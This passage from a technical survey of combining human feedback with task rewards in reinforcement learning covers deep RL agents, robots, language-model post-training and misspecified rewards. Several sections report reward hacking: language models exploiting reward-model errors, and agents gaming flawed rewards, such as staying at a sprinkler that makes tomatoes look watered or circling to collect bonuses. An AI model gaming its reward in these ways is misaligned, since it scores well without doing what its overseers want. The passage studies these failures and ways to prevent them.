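The model of the trainer can also be a neural network. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used one to predict a person's signals from images. To learn from few signals, the agent first trained part of the network on images without feedback, then stored each signal and reused it in later updates. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, reports that the trainers' skill at the task did not limit how well these agents performed.

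A network uses the same weights for every state, so a signal about one state also changes its predictions for others. This lets the agent use feedback in states the trainer has never seen, but it can also make correct feedback about one state misleading in another. Suppose the corridor had a dead end that looked like B, and the trainer rightly approved of going back from the dead end, with a βĤ of 5. If the network carried 40% of that approval over to B, "back" would get a bonus of 2 there, which is more than the gap of 1.9. Under action biasing, the agent would then go back from B.

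Stored experience can cause a different problem by keeping outdated signals in use. A DQN keeps its past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. If the designer adds the trainer's signal to the reward before storing it, the old signal stays in the buffer after β has shrunk or the trainer has changed their mind. With praise of 3 for "forward" and β shrinking by 2% per episode, finishing became the best policy again after 18 episodes. If every episode adds the same number of "forward" moves, an agent that learns equally from everything it has stored needs 39 episodes, because it is in effect using the average β so far. The designer can avoid this delay by storing only the task reward and recalculating the bonus at each update. That works for a trainer model but not for a live signal, which the person gave only once.

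Many robots also have continuous actions, such as the force to apply at each joint, so the agent cannot compare Q + βĤ for every possible action or multiply two lists of probabilities. Actor-critic methods instead use one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to output an action with a high estimated Q-value.

The policy invariance theorem still holds when the agent uses a neural network, because the theorem is about rewards and not about how the agent learns. However, the convergence results for Q-learning assume a separate estimate for each state and action. With a network, an update in one state can undo what the agent has learned about another, so the agent may settle on the wrong ranking of actions even after the trainer's influence ends. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a deep agent still finds the optimal policy for the task, and few experiments have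 tested it.

### Deciding when to listen

*Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) adapted control sharing to a DQN. At each step, an "arbiter" selects whether the agent explores at random, follows its own network or takes the action an adviser recommends. Two checks replace the fixed schedule for the adviser's influence.

The first measures how confident the agent can be in its network. If l is the network's current prediction error and l_max is the largest error so far, the probability of asking for advice is

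p = 1 / (1 − ½ ln(l/l_max))

This probability falls slowly as the error shrinks. It is 1 when the error is at its maximum, 0.30 at a hundredth of the maximum, and 0.18 at a ten-thousandth. An agent can also have a small error without knowing the task. A corridor agent that has never tried "finish" has only received rewards of 0, so it can predict them perfectly and will seldom ask for help.

The second check tracks how often the adviser agrees with the network. Trust rises by about 0.4% after each agreement and falls by about 0.2% after each disagreement, with a small extra adjustment towards 0.5. The formula is presumably meant to cap trust at 1, in which case trust in an adviser who agrees more than half the time rises to that limit. Trust in an adviser who agrees between about 17% and 50% of the time stays near 0.5. Like Sridharan's agreement rule, this check cannot identify the states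 in which the adviser is wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested the arbiter in a copy of Minecraft, where the agent had to find an object in a maze. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for picking up the object. The adviser was a program that knew the best action in every position. Each result was an average of 20 training sessions. Advice made no difference on an easy map, but on a harder one, agents with accurate advice found the optimal policy sooner and much more reliably than a DQN alone.

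After every training session, Lin and colleagues tested the agent without the adviser, so they measured what it had learned rather than how well the adviser could steer it. This tests whether the agent learned the best behavior for the task, but only for good advice on two maps. When the advice was right half the time, the agent did about as well as one without an adviser. The agreement check was meant to protect against bad advice, but it seemed to cancel the benefit of the advice as accuracy fell, and it slightly slowed learning when the advice was perfect.

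### Weighting two networks

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used action biasing with two networks, one for Q and one for Ĥ. The agent takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step. The trainer's influence therefore fades even if the agent is stuck in an endless loop, whereas such a loop can keep it high when β shrinks only at the end of an episode. In the corridor, a bias of 5 towards "back" would drop below 1.9 after about 9,700 steps, even if the agent had not finished an episode.

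Arakawa and colleagues tested simulated trainers in an eight-by-eight maze and in Taxi, a game where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The trainer approved of any move that reduced the distance to the goal, measured as if there were no walls, so its signals were wrong wherever the agent had to go around one. They also made the signals irregular and delayed them by up to two steps, and in some tests the trainer stopped giving signals after 30 episodes.

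When the trainer's signals arrived without delay, adding them to the task reward worked better than a DQN alone. With a delay, that advantage disappeared. DQN-TAMER handled the delay better and also learned fastest after the trainer had left. But it divided the credit for each signal among several recent steps, while the agent that added signals to its reward apparently did not. Part of DQN-TAMER's advantage may therefore come from handling delay better rather than from where the signal enters the algorithm.

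In a demonstration with a small robot car, software used a camera to detect approval or disapproval on a person's face. The software mistook one for the other about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to get through a maze. The demonstration included no comparison, so it does not show how much the person's reactions helped.

Arakawa and colleagues state that the agent eventually reaches the optimal DQN policy because α_h falls to 0. They did not test this separately, and a DQN may not find the optimal policy even without a trainer. Poole and Lee add that feedback calculated from distance may not represent how real people respond.

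### Learning from labels in states that never repeat

Advise counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state, which is useless if the agent never returns to exactly the same state. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the count with a network that estimates the probability that an action is one of the best. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, multiplies these probabilities by those from a DQN.

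The network's training allows for mistaken labels. If a label is correct with probability C, the probability of a "right" label is

yC + (1−y)(1−C)

and the network learns the y that makes the observed labels most likely. With C at 0.7, the best fit to six "right" and four "wrong" labels is a y of 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Advise gives 0.84 for the same labels. With sixty "right" and forty "wrong", Advise would be almost certain that the action was best, while the network's best fit would still be 0.75, since it depends on the share of "right" labels and not on their number. This prevents a long run of contradictory labels from building up into near certainty. The drawback is that the best fit to a single "right" label is 1, where Advise gives 0.7, although the network's other training data will usually hold the estimate below that.

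Wei and colleagues also gradually reduce the trainer's influence. They keep every probability from the label network between 0.5 − b and 0.5 + b, where b starts at 0.5 and shrinks at each step. When b is 0.4, the labels can favour one action over another by a factor of at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the corridor, with accurate Q-values and a softmax temperature of 1.5, a trainer who was always wrong in B could then reduce the share of visits on which the agent finishes from 78% to 28%. Once b has fallen to 0.1, the same trainer could reduce it only to 70%.

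Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target. The states were continuous, but the agent chose among five actions. A program labelled every tenth action for the first 10,000 steps. Since a designer working with people can rarely try many settings, they averaged the results over 100 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and the speed of fading. The scores are areas under the learning curve, in millions.

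| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than both alternatives. With 75% of labels correct, none of the differences were significant. With 60% correct, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than a DQN without a trainer. Deep Policy Shaping had the advantage of being given the true value of C, and the mistakes were spread evenly over all states, which suits its assumptions. The scores measure how quickly the agents earned reward, so they do not show whether the agents ended with the best policy.

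### Bonuses from a network that can be unsure

A network produces an answer even for an image unlike anything it has seen. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) tries to identify the predictions that an agent should ignore. A person watches recordings of the agent's play and marks actions and states as good or bad. Ten versions of a network's final layers learn from different samples of the marks about actions, and ten others learn from the marks about states. In addition to the task reward, the agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for taking the action the network rates highest and 0.1 for reaching a state it classifies as good. If the versions disagree too much, the agent gets no bonus.

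The published measure of disagreement about actions is flawed because it is the standard deviation of the chosen actions' numbers, which are arbitrary. If the ensemble's ten versions split evenly between actions 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.53, which is below the researchers' limit of 1, and the prediction is accepted. If they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, it is 1.58 and the prediction is rejected, although the versions disagree just as much. The limit rejected only about 3% of the predictions about actions and 15% of those about states. The ensemble still helped, because with a single version the average score in the game Bowling fell below a human expert's.

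Xiao and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games in which rewards arrive late. The agent averaged 187 in Bowling over five runs, 21.4% above the human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. The best published Bowling score for a comparable DQN was 70.5, but Deep TAMER, which ignores the game's reward, had already reached about 180. Most of the gain in Bowling may therefore come from the human signal alone. Combining the signals mattered more in Skiing, where the agent did better than one that only followed the feedback network.

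Xiao and colleagues kept the weights on the bonuses constant, which they say worked well, though the weights could also shrink over time. Their agents also fell into the familiar loop, so they added a penalty whenever two successive screens were nearly identical. This stops an agent from collecting bonuses while it stays in one place, but an agent that moves back and forth between A and B would avoid the penalty because its state changes at every step. Small bonuses can cause loops too. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.99, praise of just over 0.2 for "forward" is enough. The researchers suggest converting the bonuses into potentials in future work. Their agents scored well, but they did not test whether the bonuses had changed the best policy.

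### Continuous feedback from fifty people

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) returned to the simplest method, adding the trainer's signal to the task reward with equal weight. The method works with continuous actions because the learning algorithm needs no changes. While watching, the trainer moves a mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing keys, which gives the agent a number between −1 and 1 at every step. The researchers shifted the feedback one or two seconds earlier to allow for reaction time.

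Fifty adults with no training in the method each guided agents for ten minutes per task. A network that had learned to imitate the person's feedback then gave feedback in their place for another ten minutes. In two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a hiding opponent, the agents had a success rate up to 30% higher than agents that used the same algorithm without a trainer, and reached the same level in half the time. In a bowling game, all methods performed similarly. This is much stronger evidence about ordinary people than the earlier experiments, which had one or two researchers as trainers.

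The maze rewards happened to protect the agents from endless loops. Each step had a reward of −1 and feedback could add at most 1, so an agent could not build up a positive total by wandering, while finding the treasure was worth 10. But a detour could still earn more than a direct route. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a five-step route to the treasure with neutral feedback is worth 4.7, while a ten-step route with full praise is worth 9.1. Zhang and colleagues measured success on new mazes without the trainer, so the agents clearly learned something useful for the task, but they did not check whether the agents took the best routes.

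Ji and Chen (2025), two members of the same group, used the recordings to examine how people's standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, they found that participants often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They therefore compared each participant's scores only within windows of five seconds, treating small differences as ties, and trained a reward model to predict which of two short clips the participant preferred. In a second version, they had the models for all fifty participants vote on each pair of clips and trained a new reward model on the votes.

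These models guided the agents only after the live phase. Individual models worked better than GUIDE's imitation network for the fifteen participants with the highest scores on cognitive tests, but slightly worse in the treasure task when all fifty participants were included. Voting worked best in every condition. In both maze tasks it beat a dense reward written by experts, which the original study had treated as an upper limit. Human judgement can therefore produce a better training signal than a hand-written formula, but the result also shows that the upper limit was not the best possible performance on these tasks.

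Learning from comparisons brings back the risk that the agent never finishes the task. The model that Ji and Chen use depends only on the difference between two clips' scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. In the corridor, a constant bonus above 1.11 per step is enough to make the agent carry on forever. A designer who adds such a model's output to a task reward has to choose the constant, for example by making the average score zero.

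### Robots and people who take over

In most recent work on real robots, people correct the robot instead of scoring it. An operator watches the robot practise, takes over with a controller when the robot goes wrong, and then hands control back. The task reward is usually simple. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), for example, the robot gets 10 points for success and loses 0.05 at every other step.

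This is control sharing with a person deciding when to switch. It also lets the agent experience rewards that it could otherwise take a long time to find by chance. In the corridor, an operator who takes over in B and chooses "finish" shows the agent its first +10. HIL-SERL, an influential system of this kind, stores the corrections alongside the robot's own experience and learns from both. The task reward stays the same, so a mistaken correction does not directly change the objective.

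*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies a weakness in treating all this experience alike. A successful attempt may include a mistake that the robot made and the operator then corrected. If the agent learns from every part of the attempt in the same way, it may give the mistake some of the credit for the success.

The operator's influence usually fades because there is less to correct. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) trained robots that move around and handle objects. Corrections made up 15–20% of the recorded steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. The robots were rewarded only for success and used the corrections to improve their value estimates, without copying the operator's actions. This schedule is more natural than a fixed β because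 the operator can step in again if performance drops. But it depends on the operator's judgement, and the paper leaves the effect of operators' skill to future work.

A robot can need fewer human corrections because a second model has taken over some of the operator's role, just as a trainer model can continue to guide an agent after the trainer has left. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to notice when a robot's exploration is making no progress and to steer it back to a more promising state. Compared with other methods that use human corrections, the average success rate rose by 8.6% and human interventions fell by 57%.

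Some methods also train the robot to imitate the corrections, which can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor agent has accurate Q-values and maximises its expected Q-value plus w times the logarithm of the probability of doing what the operator did. If the operator wrongly went back from B, the agent will go back on w/1.9 of its visits to B, which is 26% when w is 0.5 and 0 only when w is 0. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* adjusts the balance in each state, so that the agent imitates people where their corrections are reliable and follows the Q-values elsewhere. *OHP-RL* (2026) also assumes that corrections may not be the best possible actions, and uses them as reference signals that shape the policy's updates.

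These studies measure success at the task, which only partly tests whether the learned policy is optimal. A robot that succeeds every time may still be slower than necessary. With a penalty of only 0.05 per step, 20 wasted steps reduce its total reward by a tenth of the reward for success.

A smaller group of studies still turns human reactions into rewards. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used a cap of electrodes to detect the brain's response when a person sees a robot make a mistake. A decoder converted these signals into rewards, which the researchers combined with the task's own reward. In a simulation, a robot arm that had to move an object past obstacles did significantly better with the combined reward than with a reward for success alone, and about as well as with a detailed hand-written reward. The person doesn't have to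 press anything, so feedback can be frequent. The comparison shows that the signals helped the arm learn, but not that they left the best policy unchanged.

### Checked answers and human preferences in language models

Developers of large language models face a similar choice about how to combine rewards. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For a maths problem, a program called a verifier can check the answer, which gives something close to a task reward. For advice or an essay, developers often use a reward model, similar in role to Ĥ, that is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

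*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that went through two stages of reinforcement learning, the second meant to make it more helpful and less harmful as well as better at reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, the first stage used only rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and consistent language. Preference rewards were added only in the last stage, once the model's reasoning was reliable enough. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites the DeepSeek paper among work indicating that preference-based reward models can lead to poor performance on checkable tasks and to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted.

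This order is the reverse of annealing because human feedback has a different purpose here. The trainer in the corridor helps the agent find the +10, so the designer can remove the advice once the agent has learned. In a language model, people's preferences are part of the goal, and removing them at the end would allow further training to undo what the model had learned from them. Using the reward model only for a short time limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not correct them, and longer training on the same combined reward would still favour responses that exploit them.

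Unlike a live trainer, a reward model is usually fixed while the language model trains on it, so it keeps rewarding a trick that a person would soon recognise. But it normally scores a complete response once, so adding a constant to every score does not change which response is best, and the language model cannot collect the same reward repeatedly by going in circles. Rewarding individual steps removes these protections. *VeriGate* (2026) tested adding the verifier's reward to every step of a solution, on top of a separate score for each step. If an algorithm simply sums such rewards, a correct solution with ten steps receives twice as much from the verifier as one with five. In the experiments, this constant mixing worked less well than using the verifier's result to determine when to use the step scores. Neither signal came from human preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence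 about them.

Several recent methods avoid adding the two rewards for the same response. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses a verifier when the answer is checkable and a reward model when it is not, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* successfully combined both kinds of task in one training run. The rewards cannot conflict on any one prompt, but they still interact because both change the same network. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that this interaction need not do harm. Training on maths and chat prompts together, with one reward model scoring both, kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains in open-ended conversation.

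Other methods use both rewards for the same response but limit the reward model's role. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) penalises responses that pass the automatic check but score below a threshold with the reward model. Earlier work used one threshold for all prompts. The new method sets each prompt's threshold to the average score of eight responses from a larger model, and this gave the strongest and most consistent improvements on a Russian instruction-following test.

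*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps the reward model's scores within a narrow range, set at 0.1 for mixed and hard-to-verify tasks. It also weights each prompt, from 0.4 for trivial prompts to 3.0 for those on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

A narrow range works like a small β. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the reward model can add or subtract at most 0.1, then every correct answer earns at least 0.9 and every wrong one at most 0.1. Between two individual answers, preferences can therefore change the ranking only if both are correct or both are wrong. But a language model often has only some chance of answering correctly, and its style of answering can affect both that chance and the answer's appeal. A plain style that is right 90% of the time but always gets the lowest preference score earns 0.8 on average. A more appealing style that is right only 75%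 of the time but always gets the highest score earns 0.85, so training would favour the less accurate style.

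## When the task's reward is itself mistaken

The guarantees in the earlier sections preserve the best policy for the task reward. Knox and Stone justify this by calling the task reward "flawless by definition". That is true when the reward defines success, as the score does in a game, because a higher reward then means more success. But designers are usually trying to describe what they want when they write a reward, and the description can leave something out. A method that preserves the best policy for the written reward keeps any such mistake in place.

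Knox and Stone's argument applies when people have "previously agreed upon" the goal and a reward function is available. They also see an advantage in learning from the trainer alone, because it lets people who cannot program a reward function choose the agent's goal.

### How often designers get the reward wrong

Both researchers later helped document how unreliable written rewards can be. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They examined ten of them closely and could calculate total rewards for nine.

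Their simplest test compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher total. For all nine, the researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores -20. Driving then scores better as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in three. To lower that limit to one trip in 100,000, the designer would have to set the score for a crash to about -1,000,000.

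Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

A car that drives badly early in training may learn from a heavy penalty never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Like annealing, this changes the reward temporarily, but it ends at a reward the designer has chosen for its own sake.

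In at least 13 of the 19 publications in the review, the task reward also included advice about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The researchers examined eight of these papers in detail, and none separated the advice from the actual goal. If a designer added a trainer's signals to one of these rewards by a method that preserves the optimal policy, the method would also preserve the earlier advice's effect on that policy, as if the advice were part of the task.

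### A corridor where finishing causes damage

Suppose "finish" in state B now breaks something. The designer would count the damage as −5 but forgot to include it, so the task reward is still +10. The agent can also "finish carefully", which ends the episode without damage for a task reward of 7. The trainer sees the damage and gives a signal worth −5 for "finish" and no other signals. With the damage included, "finish" is worth only 5, so the agent should finish carefully.

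The table shows the values a Q-learning agent compares in B after learning the task. The last column gives its return from B with the damage counted.

| Use of the objection | Finish | Finish carefully | Back | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q augmentation, fixed β | 10 | 7 | 8.1 | finish | 5 |
| Action biasing, annealed to 0 | 10 | 7 | 8.1 | finish | 5 |
| Action biasing, fixed β | 5 | 7 | 8.1 | back | 0 |
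| Permanent penalty in the reward | 5 | 7 | 5.7 | finish carefully | 7 |

With fixed Q augmentation, the agent learns a Q-value of 15 for "finish", which exactly cancels the trainer's objection. With annealed action biasing, it avoids "finish" only until the bias drops below 1.9, and then starts causing damage. Both methods work as intended, but the agent still ends up ignoring the trainer's correct objection.

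A permanent bias greater than 1.9 at the moment of choice stops the agent from finishing, but the agent then goes back instead of choosing the careful option the trainer wants, because going back has a value of 8.1 and the careful option has a value of 7. The 8.1 is calculated as if the agent will return and collect the +10. The bias stops it each time it returns, so it circles forever and earns nothing. A SARSA agent would escape once circling had lowered its value for "back" below 7.

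A permanent penalty in the reward works better because it also lowers the value of going back, since an agent that postpones the damaging finish still receives the penalty later. Here, any penalty above 3 makes the careful option best. Without the careful option, the agent would stop finishing only if the penalty exceeded 10, and it would then circle instead. Circling would be right if the damage were really worse than losing 10 units of reward. If the damage is only as bad as losing 5, finishing with damage is still better than never finishing.

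The designer therefore needs to know how bad the damage is, but a key press that means "wrong" shows only that the trainer dislikes it. With a penalty of 2, the agent would still choose "finish", which would have a value of 8.

### Repairing a reward with human feedback

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) tested permanent penalties of this kind. Periodically during training, a user sees the agent's ten best episodes, marks any unwanted behaviour and explains which part of it matters. A program creates 10,000 variations of each marked passage that keep the important part, and a network learns to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour. The agent then loses reward in proportion to the network's prediction.

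Repeated complaints therefore increase the penalty, which partly solves the problem of scale. If each complaint in the corridor subtracted 1 from the reward for "finish", the agent would switch to the careful option after the fourth complaint. The researchers tested the method on three tasks with deliberate omissions.

| Task | Missing from the reward | User's objection | Average number of marks |
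|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in a small grid | a cost for turning | four turns in a row | 3 |
| Drive on a highway | a cost for changing lanes | more than two changes in five steps | 123 |
| Manage a shop's stock | a delivery cost | more than five orders in a week | 4 |

In the grid, the original reward penalised steps forward but not turns, so the agent turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With the best penalty weight for each task, agents in the grid and the shop did about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. On the highway, the agent changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the correct reward.

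The weight still mattered. The smallest weights did not correct the behaviour in the time available, and in the grid the largest weight worked less well than one half its size. Gajcin and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties on every action can discourage good behaviour. They chose the weights by hand and ran each setting only three times. The user was a program that objected to exactly what the reward had left out, so the results show that accurate complaints can repair a reward, but not how accurate people's complaints are.

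*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead learns a correction term g from comparisons and adds it to the designer's reward. In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and a person compares its episodes with those of a second policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The method then updates g to fit all the comparisons so far.

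A person's comparison of two episodes often doesn't show which reward to correct. If the person prefers a careful finish to a damaging one, the method could raise the reward for the first by more than 3 or lower the reward for the second by the same amount. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the second, because they expect most harmful errors to be rewards that are too high. Where the designer's reward already ranks two episodes correctly, the method tries not to change it. The method weakens both tendencies over the rounds, in case the expectation is wrong.

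They tested the method on four simulated tasks with known flaws in the reward.

| Task | Result of following the flawed reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | agent stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep the highway fast | 361 |
| Dosing insulin | agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
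| Setting pandemic restrictions | strict lockdown continues when few people are infected | 6,241 |

After two updates, the method clearly outperformed all the alternatives except in the traffic task, where it matched an agent that learned a reward from comparisons alone. With nine runs per method, it was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of the other three tasks. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better in any task.

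The tomato task shows why a designer might prefer to repair a flawed reward instead of discarding it. After 1,800 comparisons, an agent that learned its reward from scratch had learned that people preferred episodes with more visits to tomatoes, so it stayed on one tomato, although only the first visit waters it. Another method corrected the designer's reward using only comparisons between the agent's own episodes. The agent headed for the sprinkler in all of them, so it learned to value the tomatoes on the way there and did not explore the rest of the grid. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, a second policy provides the contrast that these episodes lacked, and even a random policy worked about as well.

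Their guarantee also differs from policy invariance because it concerns performance on what people want rather than on the written reward. Under idealised conditions, including error-free comparisons, they prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it does at least as well on the true goal as the second policy. The agent may still fall short of the best policy.

Again, a program supplied all the judgements, using the true reward with some random errors added. In the tomato task, the method did worse when the researchers doubled the noise, which would reduce a judge's accuracy on a typical pair from 90% to 75%. It also failed when the starting reward was random, because there was nothing useful to repair. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so some exploitable errors probably remained.

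### A temporary guide or evidence about the goal

In their 2011 Mountain Car study, Knox and colleagues treated the trainer as a temporary guide, requiring that the trainer's influence not change which policies are optimal in the long run, well after training ends. An agent that always deferred to a trainer could never correct the trainer's errors. The designer may also have considered things the trainer can't see. The driving review lists passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car behaves, and a trainer may represent only one of them. If a company knows about the damage in the corridor and accepts it, a trainer who objects is asking for a different task.

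The opposing view is that the task reward is also a human judgement, and often an earlier and less informed one. The designer wrote it before seeing what the agent would do, whereas the trainer watches the agent act. Eight groups described their reward design to the driving review's researchers, and all eight had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. If a designer may change the reward after watching the agent, it is hard to see why a trainer's reaction to the same behaviour should have no lasting effect. Developers of language models already accept this view when they make people's preferences part of the goal.

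The driving review provides a test for choosing between these roles. Knox and colleagues accept changes to the reward after someone has watched the agent if the observation changed the designer's understanding of what counts as success. Hints that help the agent learn belong in a separate shaping reward. By this test, a trainer's complaint about "stay" in A is a hint about the quickest route, so its influence should fade. The complaint about damage in B concerns the outcome, so its influence should last. But both reach the agent as the same key press, so the designer has to give trainers a way to show which kind they mean, such as the explanations in Gajcin and colleagues' system.

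### Telling a mistaken trainer from a mistaken reward

When the two signals conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict does not show which. Suppose that in 10% of tasks, some kind of damage matters but the designers forgot to include it in the reward, and that in the rest it doesn't matter. A trainer objects 90% of the time when the damage matters and 20% of the time when it doesn't. After an objection, the chance that the reward is wrong is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one in three. If designers forget the damage in 30% of tasks, that chance rises to about two in three. The agent cannot learn these rates from the conflict. A repeated objection from the same trainer may not help either, because the trainer may be repeating the same mistake.

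Some of the earlier methods for detecting bad trainers judge the trainer by the task reward, so they assume that the reward is correct. In the damaged corridor, episodes ending in "finish" earn the highest total reward, so REPaIR would treat the label "wrong" for that action as a mistake and reverse it. Yamagata and colleagues' method would lower its estimate of the trainer's accuracy for the same reason.

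To do better, an agent needs a realistic account of how trainers make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of people's errors assume their behaviour stays fixed. This is a poor assumption for trainers who raise their standards as the agent improves.

The agent also needs a model of how designers make mistakes. One approach, inverse reward design, assumes that a designer's reward leads to good behaviour in the settings where they tested it. If nothing breakable stood near the exit during testing, rewards with and without a penalty for damage would have produced the same behaviour, so the missing penalty is no evidence that the designer accepts the damage. If the designer watched the agent break things and left the reward unchanged, the omission looks deliberate.

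Testing the agent in a different setting can provide more evidence. If the designer moves the breakable object and the trainer stops objecting to "finish", the objection was probably about the damage. If the trainer still objects, they may have misunderstood the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* makes this argument more generally. Two sources narrow down the possible goals further than either alone if each rules out some that the other allows. Within a single environment, most sources leave similar sets of goals possible, but data from several environments could rule out some of those goals.

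Disagreement among several people is a weaker clue. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes an agent more cautious where people's ratings vary, but it explicitly assumes that the reward's errors are limited by the amount of uncertainty. If all the raters watch from an angle that hides the damage, they will agree and still be wrong.

The agent has to act before it has better evidence. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that the agent should become less certain about the goal when two sources conflict. Multiplying the probabilities from both sources works badly because every possible goal is very unlikely according to one of them. Adding the two rewards produces a single compromise, which hides the conflict. The paper recommends keeping a range of possible goals, avoiding actions that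 would make any of them unachievable, and asking for more information.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where one reward favoured cake and the other toast. Both require dough, so the agent should make dough and then stop. Their two methods were the least likely to let the stronger reward determine the agent's behaviour, but with them the agent sometimes did nothing. The experiments did not include asking a person. They also proved that, in the worst case, following a goal from their main method's range is as bad as following the worse of the two original rewards.

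In the damaged corridor, going forward is useful whichever signal is right, so the agent should go forward and ask in B. Suppose it considers the trainer and the task reward equally likely to be right. "Finish" is then worth 7.5 on average, and the careful option 7. If the agent asks first, it can choose the careful option when the trainer is right and "finish" when the reward is right, for an average of 8.5 before discounting. Discounting lowers this to 7.65 if the answer takes one step, which is still slightly better than finishing at once, but to 6.9 if the answer takes two steps, in which case the agent does better to finish. If the trainer never notices the damage, the two signals agree and the agent has no reason to ask.
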